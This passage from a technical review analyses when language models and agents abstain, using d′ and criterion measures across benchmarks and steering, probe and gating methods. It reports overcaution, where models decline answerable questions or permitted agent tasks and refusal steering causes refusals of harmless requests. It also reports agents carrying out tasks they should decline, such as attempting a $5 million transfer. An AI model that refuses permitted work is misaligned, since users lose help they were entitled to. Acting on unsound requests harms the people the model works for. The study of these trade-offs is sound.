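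Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknowable answers to nearly zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Average recall was almost the same for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy and recall rose together on the school mathematics problems, but more accurate models had lower recall on questions whose answers had recently changed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but comparisons between versions of the same model are still informative.

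### What recall and precision can reveal

Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were correct. It was generally high, so they concentrated on recall. But precision depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. The table shows precision for the three invented models used earlier to introduce d′ and c, first with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions and then with four unanswerable questions for every answerable one.

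| Model | Recall | Over-abstention | Precision, equal mix | Precision, four to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Cautious version | 80% | 33% | 71% | 91% |
| Selective version | 80% | 10% | 89% | 97% |

With the second mix, precision is above 90 percent for all three models, even though the cautious version declines a third of the answerable questions. The mix varies between the datasets in AbstentionBench. The altered mathematics and science sets contain equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. In FreshQA, a set about current affairs, a question counts as unanswerable only if its answer changed between October 28 and December 18, 2024.

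For a single dataset, recall, precision and the number of questions of each kind are enough to calculate the over-abstention rate, and from that d′ and c. Average recall across datasets doesn't determine d′ or c, because two models could both have a recall of 60 percent but over-abstention rates of 20 and 5 percent, which give d′ values of 1.09 and 1.90. The flat recall in Llama 3.1 therefore doesn't show whether larger models discriminate better, worse or equally well.

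The same problem affects a result in favour of prompting. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall, in both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant loss of precision. On a balanced dataset, this would suggest better discrimination, because lowering the threshold alone reduces precision from 83 to 71 percent in the example. With the four-to-one mix, the same shift lowers precision by only four points, which would be easy to miss. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the prompt is unlikely to fix a lack of reasoning about uncertainty, but average recall and precision don't show whether it made the models better at choosing when to abstain.

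### Stages of training and reasoning

Some of the models in AbstentionBench differ by a known training step, which makes them easier to compare. Tülu 3 is a series of open models whose developers published a saved copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised recall on most groups of questions, but supervised fine-tuning sharply lowered it on questions with missing context, possibly because the training data contained few of them. The final stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers, lowered recall again, in line with the controlled experiments by Shi and colleagues.

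The gains from the earlier stages may be inflated because Tülu's training data includes examples from CoCoNot, a dataset that is also a source of test questions for AbstentionBench.

Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Recall was 24 percent lower on average in the reasoning models. It also fell on mathematics and science problems, where the extra training had made the models more accurate. F1 fell too, but that doesn't rule out a change of threshold, since F1 usually falls when a model that already abstains too rarely starts to abstain even less.

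The chains of thought partly support the threshold explanation. They contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers, so the models often expressed doubt and then answered anyway. Precision fell when the judge also read the chains of thought, so some of the extra doubts concerned answerable questions. But the models also often invented the missing part of a problem and solved the completed version. Inventing the missing part could weaken both the evidence that the problem is unanswerable and the model's willingness to act on that evidence.

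More reasoning did not improve abstention. As the limit on one model's chain of thought rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy increased, but its abstention recall stayed flat on the school mathematics problems and fell on the UMWP word problems. Results were mixed for OpenAI's o1, which lets users choose only a general level of reasoning effort.

### Tasks that an agent should not carry out

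In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks such as cancelling a flight or sending money. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, while the other has one change that should make it refuse or ask for clarification. The change might remove a necessary detail, disable a tool, add a contradictory instruction or place a legal hold on a file.

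A model passes a pair if it carries out the sound task and declines the other, so a model that always acts or always declines scores zero. The 17 models tested passed between 33.0 and 59.5 percent of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the best result. Gemini discriminated better between the two kinds of task, with a d′ of 2.06 compared with 1.73 for Claude, but it was too ready to act, with a criterion of 0.56. Claude was almost neutral, with a criterion of 0.01.

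Liu and colleagues calculated d′ and c using abstentions on the two kinds of task in place of recall and over-abstention. A higher c again means fewer abstentions. Across models, d′ ranged from 0.99 to 2.06, and the 95 percent intervals for the lowest and highest values do not overlap. The models therefore differ in how well they distinguish the two kinds of task, as well as in how readily they act.

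### Two newer models, two kinds of change

The next table compares two pairs of successive releases. The first two columns are calculated from the published d′ and c.

| Model | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it should act | d′ | c | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56% | 13% | 1.27 | 0.49 | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 8% | 1.32 | 0.76 | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 21% | 1.37 | 0.13 | 49% |
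| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 9% | 1.78 | 0.47 | 53% |

Both newer models abstained less often on questions where they should have abstained, so a test that measured only recall would have shown two declines. For DeepSeek, the change was almost entirely in the criterion. If d′ had stayed at 1.27 and only c had risen, the rates for V4 Pro would have been 45 and 8 percent, almost the same as the actual ones. The 95 percent interval for the rise in c is 0.14 to 0.41, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

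GPT-5.5 also became more willing to act, but it lost far fewer correct abstentions than a shift in criterion alone would have caused. With GPT-5.4's d′ and the new criterion, it would have abstained on 59 percent of the tasks it should decline and 12 percent of those it should carry out. It actually abstained on 66 percent and 9 percent, which is better on both.

The evidence that GPT-5.5 discriminates better than GPT-5.4 is weaker than the evidence that its criterion changed. If the two estimates of d′ are independent, a rough 95 percent interval for the rise of 0.41 is 0.07 to 0.75. Unequal curve widths could also explain part of the rise. With a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, moving GPT-5.4's threshold until its over-abstention rate matched GPT-5.5's would have raised its measured d′ to 1.59, which would account for about half of the observed rise. The improvement was also uneven.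 GPT-5.5 passed 41 percent of the pairs with contradictory instructions, compared with 19 percent for GPT-5.4, but only 33 percent of the pairs with ambiguous instructions, compared with 50 percent for GPT-5.4.

A comparison between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro needs fewer assumptions. Both abstained on about 5 or 6 percent of the tasks they should have carried out, and they completed nearly equal shares of those tasks. But Pro correctly declined about 21 percentage points more of the tasks it should not have carried out, with a 95 percent interval of 15 to 27 points. A threshold shift can't produce that difference. However, Pro is both a newer model and a higher-tier one, so the gain may not come from the newer generation.

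### Prompts that asked agents for restraint

Liu and colleagues also tested two additions to the system prompts of three models. The mild one told the agent that it could ask a question or decline if something important was unclear. The strong one required the agent to check that the request was unambiguous and consistent, that the tools could fulfill it, and that the tools' results did not contradict it.

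| Model | Added prompt | Over-abstention | d′ | c | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 5.4% | 1.49 | 0.85 | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Mild | 9.9% | 1.72 | 0.42 | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strong | 11.5% | 1.90 | 0.24 | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 7.6% | 1.32 | 0.76 | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mild | 14.5% | 1.35 | 0.38 | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strong | 9.5% | 1.80 | 0.40 | 58.2% |
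| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 18.8% | 1.73 | 0.01 | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mild | 29.1% | 1.79 | −0.34 | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong | 40.7% | 1.77 | −0.65 | 51.2% |

Claude's results are close to a pure change of criterion. Claude started near a neutral threshold, so each addition made it worse overall. The mild prompt also mainly shifted DeepSeek's criterion, but this helped because DeepSeek had been acting too readily.

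For DeepSeek, the strong prompt raised d′ from 1.35 with the mild version to 1.80 and left the criterion almost unchanged. DeepSeek declined more of the tasks it should have declined and fewer of those it should have carried out, which shifting a single threshold cannot achieve. The instruction may have made the model check more carefully. Liu and colleagues wrote the strong prompt knowing which eight kinds of problem the benchmark contains, so the prompt may help less with problems it doesn't list.

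### A slope and a crossing point

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* replaces the yes-or-no labels of most benchmarks with a graded scale of evidence. Each question in its diagnostic, called FLIPACT, describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. Dong and colleagues give the situation a number v, with 0 as the goal, and the tool an effect e. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer it brings the situation to the goal:

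ΔU = |v| − |v + e|

For a very dry room, v is −2. A humidifier with an effect of +2 brings the room to 0, so ΔU is 2. An industrial dehumidifier with an effect of −3 takes the room to −5, so ΔU is −3. The correct answer is yes whenever ΔU is above 0. In a dangerously wet room the correct answers are reversed, so a model can't succeed just by knowing what each tool does.

The diagnostic then fits a curve to the share of questions that a model answers with yes:

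P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The slope a measures sensitivity, or discrimination, because a steeper curve separates helpful actions from harmful ones more sharply. The crossing point τ is the level of evidence at which the model answers yes half the time. A model with a higher τ acts less readily, which is the opposite of what a higher c means in *AgentAbstain*.

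Dong and colleagues fitted the curve to 44 open models. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, for example from 0.34 to 0.58 between the 4- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Size did not determine the crossing point, which was +2.18 in one release of Mistral Small and −1.10 in a later release with the same 24 billion parameters. The earlier release therefore acted too rarely and the later one too often.

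The fitted numbers suggest more precision than the models' behaviour supports. Models mostly responded to whether an action made things worse, and were no more likely to approve a very helpful action than a slightly helpful one. In 9 of the 21 models with the most reliable estimates, the share of yes answers never reached one half, so the crossing point comes from the fitted curve alone. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the crossing point's sign and on how models rank. For four models, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No", since it largely disappeared when Dong and colleagues added results from questions where "No" meant acting.

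### Moving the criterion and raising sensitivity

The same study tried to change the criterion and d′ separately. In the main test, on the When2Call benchmark, adding a steering vector shifted the criterion toward acting in all five models. In three of them, the shift was at least three times as large as with random vectors of the same length. In the other two, it was small and failed a control. The researchers chose each steering strength from those that kept d′ within 25 percent of its original value, so d′ stayed stable partly because of that choice.

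They then trained each of four models to reproduce the answers of its steered copy, which put the shift into the model's parameters. In a separate experiment, they trained the same models on the correct answers. The table shows results from both experiments for Qwen3-8B on questions held back from training. The shares of yes answers are calculated from the fitted curves.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Slope a | Crossing point τ | Yes at ΔU = 2 | Yes at ΔU = −2 | Accuracy |
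|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 2.33 | 46% | 12% | 60% |
| Trained on its steered copy | 0.55 | −2.11 | 91% | 52% | 64% |
| Trained on correct answers | 1.09 | −0.02 | 90% | 10% | 78% |

Training on the steered copy made the model approve far more helpful actions, but also about half of the harmful ones. Across the four models, sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift carried over to six other benchmarks, where the criterion moved toward acting in all 23 combinations tested. On the five benchmarks where the researchers could measure AUROC, it changed by no more than about 0.01. This is stronger evidence than the steering results that discrimination did not change.

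Training on correct answers was the only intervention that clearly raised sensitivity. The slope increased by about 0.5 to 1.2 in the four models, and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points. The improvement did not carry over to the other benchmarks, where d′ rose in some cases and fell in others, and training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size.

When Dong and colleagues chose the sign and strength of steering using 50 labeled examples per benchmark, steering seldom reduced accuracy. But on benchmarks with a fixed answer word, a constant logit bias chosen the same way did as well in 19 of 20 comparisons, as expected if steering acts as a uniform shift.

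### Other differences between models and tasks

The causes of a change between two releases are usually unknown. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's new criterion is what one would expect from training that rewards action. But V4 Pro differs from V3.2 in many other ways, and no experiment changed only the reward. The Tülu checkpoints and controlled training experiments are better evidence about causes, though they cover fewer and smaller models.

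The software that connects a model to its tools matters too. Moving Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's software to OpenClaw, another agent system, raised its accuracy from 79 to 92 percent on tasks it should decline and lowered it from 76 to 70 percent on the others. The company serving the model changed at the same time, so the software may not be the only cause. Each pair of DeepSeek and GPT releases ran on the same software, so software doesn't explain the differences between them.

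Agent tasks can also require a model to look for a problem before it can respond to it, which most question answering does not. In scenarios where the problem appeared only during the task, the agent never found it in 23 percent of failed runs. These failures lower d′ even if the model would have declined after seeing the problem. In another 74 percent, the agent went ahead after the problem appeared in a tool's output, but the model may not have recognized it.

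Some tasks call for abstention because of the stakes, even when the agent has all the information it needs. One instruction requested a transfer of $5 million from a personal account. Three models attempted it and failed only because the account held less than $5,000. Better judgment about such requests would raise a model's d′ without helping it notice that a passage lacks an answer.

A criterion measured on one kind of task may not apply to another. Dong and colleagues found that models with higher sensitivity on FLIPACT also had higher d′ on three of four other benchmarks, but the crossing point was almost uncorrelated with the criterion on When2Call (−0.01). GPT-5.5's greater willingness to carry out tasks is therefore weak evidence about how readily it would answer a question with a false premise.

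## Trials of interventions that depend on the input

A gate controls whether, or how strongly, an intervention is applied to each question, based on a signal from that question. It can therefore raise abstention mainly on questions that the signal marks as likely unanswerable. The benefit depends on how good the signal is and on whether the model was already using it. Few experiments have compared a gated intervention with the same intervention applied to every question.

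### The worked example with a gate

The model in the earlier bell-curve example had a d′ of 1.5. With its threshold at 1.5, it abstained on 50 percent of unanswerable questions and 7 percent of answerable ones. Suppose a gate opens on 84 percent of unanswerable questions and 16 percent of answerable ones. When the gate is open, an intervention makes the model abstain 97 percent of the time, whatever the question. When it is closed, the model behaves as before. The two rates become

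recall = 0.84 × 0.97 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.89

over-abstention = 0.16 × 0.97 + 0.84 × 0.07 = 0.21

A uniform shift with the same recall would raise over-abstention to 40 percent. Balanced accuracy is 84 percent with the gate, and no uniform shift could raise it above about 77 percent for this model.

The calculation assumes that the gate and the model err independently, so the model still declines half of the unanswerable questions the gate misses. If the gate missed only unanswerable questions that the model wrongly answers, and opened on every answerable question that the model wrongly declines, recall would be 81 percent and over-abstention 16 percent.

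Nearly all of the improvement comes from the signal. The gate's own rates of 84 and 16 percent correspond to a d′ of 1.99, and the gated model reaches 2.05, so declining every question on which the gate opens would work almost as well. A gate that opened at random on half of all questions would lower d′ from 1.5 to 0.6, with recall at about 74 percent and over-abstention at 52 percent.

A gate that uses the same evidence as the model also does not improve the separation between answerable and unanswerable questions if its push never shrinks as that evidence grows, because the questions stay in the same order.

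### On-off gates for safety refusals

The simplest gate is a switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built one for harmful requests, because a fixed refusal vector makes models refuse harmless requests too. Their method uses a behaviour vector v, which causes refusals, and a condition vector c, which detects the kind of request. If h is the activation, the later layers receive

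h + f × α × v

where α is the steering strength, and f is 1 if h is similar enough to its projection on c and 0 otherwise. In its basic form, this similarity equals the cosine between h and c without its sign. In some layers the comparison works the other way round, with low similarity opening the gate. A search over labeled prompts picks the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison.

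The condition vector came from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and as many harmless instructions. In one example, Lee and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to name two countries that use the euro. The model refused when they applied the refusal vector alone. With the gate, it answered, but it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country. A gate can prevent an unnecessary refusal, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

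*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar comparison between raising one internal feature linked to refusal for every prompt and raising it only for prompts that a classifier labeled unsafe. The table shows refusal rates on the WildGuard prompts, with d′ and c calculated from them.

| Steering | Refuses unsafe | Refuses safe | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
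| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 1.76 | 0.67 |
| Every prompt | 96.0% | 68.4% | 1.28 | −1.12 |
| Only prompts labeled unsafe | 85.9% | 9.1% | 2.41 | 0.13 |

Steering every prompt also lowered accuracy on MMLU's exam questions from 68.8 to 36.0 percent, while gated steering lowered it only to 66.2 percent. Most of the benefit must come from the classifier. If its errors were independent of the model's, these figures imply that it flagged about 73 percent of unsafe prompts and 5 percent of safe ones, which gives the classifier alone a d′ of about 2.3.

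Later designs for safety refusals vary the steering strength. According to an overview in *ALTSTEER* (2026), AdaSteer adjusts it using directions for harmfulness and rejection, and AlphaSteer learns a steering rule under a constraint meant to leave harmless requests alone. These results don't show how well a gate works for abstention, because harmful requests can often be recognized from their wording, which is less often true of questions whose passage or picture lacks the answer.

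### A graded gate made from sparse features

Hasanov and colleagues built a gate for abstention itself. Their method, Dr. No, relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few feature directions chosen from a large set:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ is that feature's strength for the current input. For LLaVA, each layer has 32,768 features, and nearly all have zero strength for any one input.

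To find features linked to abstention, Hasanov and colleagues took 5,000 answerable questions about photographs and made 20,000 unanswerable ones in four equal groups, by pairing a question with the wrong picture, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise, or removing the correct option from the list. They kept only the unanswerable questions that LLaVA declined and the answerable ones it got right, then looked for features whose average strengths differed greatly between these two sets. In layer 24, the strongest abstention feature had average strengths of 19.9 and 4.5, and its AUROC on these questions was 0.998.

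The steering vector adds the directions of the top three abstention features and subtracts those of the top three features for answering, after scaling each to length 1. A gate value g between 0 and 1 then multiplies this vector:

g = 1/(1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

The signal u is the average strength of the abstention features at the last token of the prompt. The midpoint τ is halfway between the average signals for declined and answered questions, and T is a quarter of the distance between those averages. In the mining set, a typical declined question therefore has a signal 2T above τ and a gate value of 0.88, while a typical answered question has a signal 2T below τ and a gate value of 0.12. With a steering strength of 5, the pushes are 4.4 and 0.6. The gate value never reaches zero, but the push on an easy question may be too small to change anything.

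The method adds the vector at every token of the prompt, including the image tokens, but not at the tokens of the reply. It increased running time by about 1 percent and memory use by half a gigabyte.

Because of the filter, the features distinguish questions LLaVA declined from questions it answered, so they may partly reflect the reply the model was about to give. To the extent that they do, the gate pushes hardest on questions the model was already likely to decline, which moves the criterion without improving discrimination. The gate can improve discrimination only if the features also carry information about answerability that the model doesn't use in its reply.

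### Results against simpler methods

Hasanov and colleagues compared Dr. No with dense steering, which builds a vector from the activations without a sparse autoencoder. They also tried six uncertainty methods, which let the model answer and then reject the answer if a score is too low or too high. One of these, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and measures the probability the model gives to "True". Another, semantic entropy, samples five answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

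The table gives the combined scores used earlier for the abstention prompt: paired accuracy for AAD, IASD and IVQD, and the harmonic mean of the two accuracies for the other tests. The uncertainty column shows the highest score among the six methods on each test, which slightly overstates their performance as a group.

| Model and test | No change | Best uncertainty method | Dense steering | Dr. No |
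|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, UNK-VQA | 35.2 | 37.3 | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA, AAD (answer missing from options) | 24.6 | 41.3 | 25.9 | 30.2 |
| LLaVA, IASD (options don't fit question) | 37.2 | 49.4 | 40.0 | 45.5 |
| LLaVA, IVQD (question doesn't fit picture) | 53.4 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 57.6 |
| Qwen, UNK-VQA | 19.5 | 38.3 | – | 39.6 |
| Qwen, AAD | 37.7 | 54.9 | – | 52.2 |
| Qwen, IASD | 41.4 | 56.9 | – | 58.5 |
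| Qwen, IVQD | 31.2 | 55.9 | – | 50.7 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 71.1 | 76.1 | – | 77.6 |
| Qwen, MuSiQue | 61.1 | 61.1 | – | 59.9 |

Dr. No improved on the unsteered model in nine of the ten rows and on the best uncertainty method in five. It failed most clearly with LLaVA on AAD, where it scored 11 points below a simple cut-off on the probability of the answer. Hasanov and colleagues explain that the picture and question still fit each other when only the correct option is missing, so the features respond weakly. Yet a quarter of the unanswerable questions used to find the features were also missing only the correct option. The filter may have removed many of these, because it kept only questions that LLaVA had already declined, and LLaVA declined fewer than a third on AAD.

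With LLaVA, Dr. No did best relative to the uncertainty methods when the question didn't fit the picture. With Qwen, it was five points behind them on that subset but ahead on IASD. So it isn't clear which defects suit this kind of steering.

On MuSiQue, Dr. No scored slightly below the unsteered model. A missing fact there may become apparent only after the model has connected several passages, but the gate takes its reading before the model writes anything.

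### How far to trust gains of one or two points

On UNK-VQA, the 95 percent interval is 38.0 to 39.5 for Dr. No and 36.9 to 38.8 for P(True). The intervals overlap. There could still be a real difference, especially since both methods answered the same questions, but Hasanov and colleagues don't give an interval for the difference. A fixed logit bias reached 38.0 at its best setting, so most of the gain over the unsteered model could come from a better threshold.

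Dr. No's advantage over dense steering depends on the steering strength. At a strength of 3, Dr. No had accuracies of 33.4 percent on answerable questions and 44.8 percent on unanswerable ones, almost the same as dense steering's 33.1 and 45.2 percent. With stronger steering, when both methods had accuracies of about 50 percent on unanswerable questions, Dr. No got 31.5 percent of the answerable ones right and dense steering got 27.5 percent.

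Some checks support the method. Steering with randomly selected features gave a harmonic mean of 35.6, hardly better than no steering, so the choice of features matters. Repeating the feature search with three random seeds changed the score by only about 0.2 points.

Hasanov and colleagues also reworded the "Unanswerable" option and reported that steering still raised the harmonic mean by more than three points. But for the option "The image does not provide enough information", their harmonic means don't match their accuracies. The unsteered accuracies of 32.9 and 46.1 percent give a harmonic mean of 38.4, not the published 34.8, and the steered accuracies of 25.6 and 63.0 percent give 36.4, not 38.4. If the accuracies are right, rewording the option raised the harmonic mean as much as steering had with the original wording, and steering then lowered it.

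None of the experiments isolates the gate's effect. The ablations, which remove one component at a time, cover the features and the direction of steering but not the gate, and it is unclear whether dense steering used one. The tuning procedure tried each setting with and without the gate and selected the gate in every final configuration, which is weak evidence in its favour. But the search covered 216 combinations of settings for LLaVA, while each uncertainty method had only one threshold to tune.

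### Steering with and without a gate

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, come closer to testing gating. They used 4,000 questions from PopQA, all answerable, so the test concerns gaps in knowledge. Three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters answered each question once by always choosing the most probable word and five more times by random sampling. If none of the six answers was correct, the researchers classed the error as uncertain when at most two samples repeated the first answer and as confident when at least four did.

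Steering every question toward "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points on confident errors. Shifting a single threshold would produce much the same pattern, because it first changes the replies to questions near the threshold. A gate would need a signal that identifies confident errors to catch them without declining every other question.

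Sadeghi and Becker then steered the model only when a probe flagged the question before the model answered. They decided in advance that, compared with steering on every question, this gate should keep at least 80 percent of the added abstention on uncertain errors and cause at most half as many new abstentions on questions the model had answered correctly. The gate protected correct answers, but it met both conditions in only one of the three models, Qwen3.5-9B.

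The study also suggests using different directions for the gate and the push. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed the model's behaviour. The two directions were less clearly distinct for "unknown". Conditional activation steering already uses separate vectors, while Dr. No uses the same abstention features for both purposes.

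### Sending suspicious questions to a different prompt

A gate can also choose which prompt the model gets. Wagner tested this on 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 without, none used to train the probe. A challenge prompt told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. With the ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B never explicitly disputed a premise.

Wagner compared giving the challenge prompt with every question, with a random 35 percent, and with the 35 percent that a probe rated least answerable. The table shows how often each model disputed false and sound premises, and the d′ calculated from those two rates.

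| Questions with the challenge prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: false / sound | d′ | Qwen2.5-7B: false / sound | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% / 57% | 0.47 | 76% / 78% | −0.07 |
| Random 35% | 26% / 20% | 0.20 | 27% / 27% | 0.00 |
| 35% selected by the probe | 42% / 14% | 0.88 | 41% / 16% | 0.77 |

With the challenge prompt on every question, Llama's responses wrongly challenged more than half of the sound ones, for example by stating that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen's responses did not discriminate between sound questions and those with false premises. The probe greatly improved both models. With Llama's d′ unchanged at 0.47, a uniform shift that reduced false challenges to 14 percent would have caught 27 percent of the false premises, while the probe-gated version caught 42 percent.

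The gated models discriminated about as well as the probe alone. The probe's AUROCs on CREPE were 0.73 for Llama and 0.71 for Qwen, which correspond to d′ values of 0.87 and 0.78 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. As in the worked example, the selectivity came from the gate's signal.

Based on the published rates, with equal numbers of sound and unsound questions, the precision of Llama's challenges rose from 56 to 75 percent, and the number of correct challenges for each false one rose from 1.3 to 3.0. Both gains are smaller than Wagner's description of precision as roughly tripling. The gated model still answered more than half of the false-premise questions as if the premise were true.

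A model that disputes a false premise may still explain the error incorrectly. Wagner compared Llama's explicit challenges to false premises with reference corrections, using a model that classifies whether one text supports another. Only 53 percent of the challenges passed, though some of the rest may have been valid corrections worded differently from the reference.

### Two thresholds instead of one

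A system that must avoid both giving wrong answers and answering unanswerable questions can use a separate signal for each. Wagner's policy answers a SelfAware question only if a probe's answerability score and a second score, based on the model's confidence in its output, are both high enough. The policy is allowed to answer at most 15 percent of unanswerable questions and at most 50 percent of the answerable questions that the model gets wrong.

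Wagner set the thresholds on one part of the data and counted errors on a second part without changing them. On the second part, the policy for Llama-3.1-8B answered none of 41 unanswerable questions. If the true rate of such errors were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁴¹, which falls to 5 percent when p is 0.07. The upper bound on the rate is therefore 7 percent, within the budget. The policy also answered 3 of 18 questions that the model got wrong, for an upper bound of 38 percent. Each bound has 95 percent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 percent confidence.

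If future questions come from the same source, this certificate guarantees that the frozen policy's long-run error rates are below the two budgets, unless the second part of the data was an unlucky sample. It doesn't apply to other kinds of question, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right or that the policy lets through any particular number of good answers.

Wagner measured that last quantity on a third part of the data. The two-threshold policy gave 12 of the 16 answers that Llama gets right (75 percent), compared with 5 (31 percent) for a single threshold on confidence and 13 (81 percent) for a learned score that combines both signals. All three policies met both budgets. The sample is small, however, and the two-threshold policy and the learned score differ by only one answer. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure with 100 random divisions of the data, it produced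 a certificate 68 times, with average coverage of 59 percent.

The results for other models are mixed. Across all five models, the two-threshold policy met both budgets in two, Llama and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. The learned score also met them in two, and a single threshold on either signal met them in three, though usually with low coverage. An advantage of separate thresholds is that a developer can see which error each one controls.

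### Conformal abstention

The single threshold on confidence in this comparison is a form of conformal abstention, which Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024. A developer chooses an acceptable error rate, measures errors on labeled questions at different thresholds, and selects a threshold that keeps the error rate below the chosen limit at a stated confidence level. The method works with any score and doesn't change how the score ranks questions.

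A poor ranking then leads to needless abstention. Suppose a system may answer at most 15 percent of unanswerable questions, and its scores for answerable and unanswerable questions follow two bell curves of equal width. With a d′ of 2.5, it can attempt 93 percent of answerable questions. With a d′ of 1.5, it can attempt 68 percent. With a useless score, it can attempt only 15 percent, because it has to decline both kinds equally often.

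Wagner's certificates for CREPE show, with real questions, that limiting answers to false-premise questions can also prevent most answers to sound ones. For four of the five models, a threshold on the probe kept the share of false-premise questions answered to at most 15 percent. On the test questions, these four attempted only 9 to 25 percent of the sound ones. The guarantee was valid, but a service that declines at least three-quarters of reasonable questions would have few uses.

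### Monitoring a chain of reasoning

Wagner's probe and Dr. No both take their readings before the reply begins. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead monitor a reasoning model while it works. They found that models often noticed that a mathematics problem lacked a condition, but then invented one or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

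They trained a linear probe on the models' reasoning on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems from SUM, the set of altered problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. At natural breaks in the reasoning, such as the word "wait", the method averages the probe's predictions over all tokens so far. If the average exceeds a threshold, the method inserts an instruction that forbids unstated assumptions and tells the model to reply "I don't know" if any necessary information is missing. It also prompts the model to finish early.

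The table shows results on SUM and on the simpler UMWP word problems, without and with the intervention. The original prompt already allowed "I don't know".

| Model | Recall, SUM | Accuracy on answerable, SUM | Recall, UMWP | Accuracy on answerable, UMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% | 31% → 55% | 78% → 77% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% | 48% → 77% | 90% → 90% |
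| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% | 50% → 60% | 90% → 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% | 80% → 87% | 94% → 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% | 82% → 93% | 94% → 92% |

Recall rose in every row, by as much as 53 points, and accuracy fell by at most about 2.5 points. Liu and colleagues don't give over-abstention rates, so d′ can't be calculated, but the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on UMWP suggest better discrimination. Its recall rose from 48 to 77 percent. If its over-abstention rate had started at 1 percent, a threshold shift alone would have raised that rate to about 6 percent. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, so nearly all of those added abstentions would have had to replace wrong answers.

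Much less is certain for SUM. The models failed to solve 30 to 39 percent of the answerable problems even before the intervention, so they could abstain needlessly on many of these without any change in accuracy.

The experiments also don't test inserting the instruction for every problem. The instruction tells the model to abstain only under certain conditions, so it may be effective without the monitor. A comparison of triggers gives partial evidence that the monitor matters. When Liu and colleagues used an interim reply of "I don't know" as the trigger instead of the probe, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on only 42 percent of the unanswerable SUM problems, and its accuracy was no better. For Qwen3-8B on UMWP, the same trigger raised recall to 91 percent but lowered accuracy to 90 percent, so the choice of trigger there was mostly a trade-off between recall and accuracy.

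The instruction accounted for much of the effect. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B declined 26 percent of the unanswerable SUM problems instead of 61 percent, even though the probe still made it finish early. When a model was forced to stop, it often invented an answer.

### Computing the strength for each question

A switch applies the same steering strength to every question it flags. In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) describe MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), which computes a strength for each input. "Abstention" here means that the steering method makes no change when it can't make a confident correction, not that the model declines a question.

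MERA uses a probe that predicts how likely the model is to make an error. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) states its rule as finding the shortest vector that brings the predicted probability of error down to a limit α. With a logistic probe that has weights w and constant k, the predicted log-odds of an error are s = w·h + k. The shortest sufficient vector points directly against w, and its length is

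(s − log[α/(1 − α)])/|w|

if s is above the limit, and zero otherwise. With α = 0.5 and weights of length 2, a question with s = 3 gets a push of length 1.5, one with s = 1.5 gets a push of 0.75, and one with s = −1 gets none. The first two questions end up with the same predicted error.

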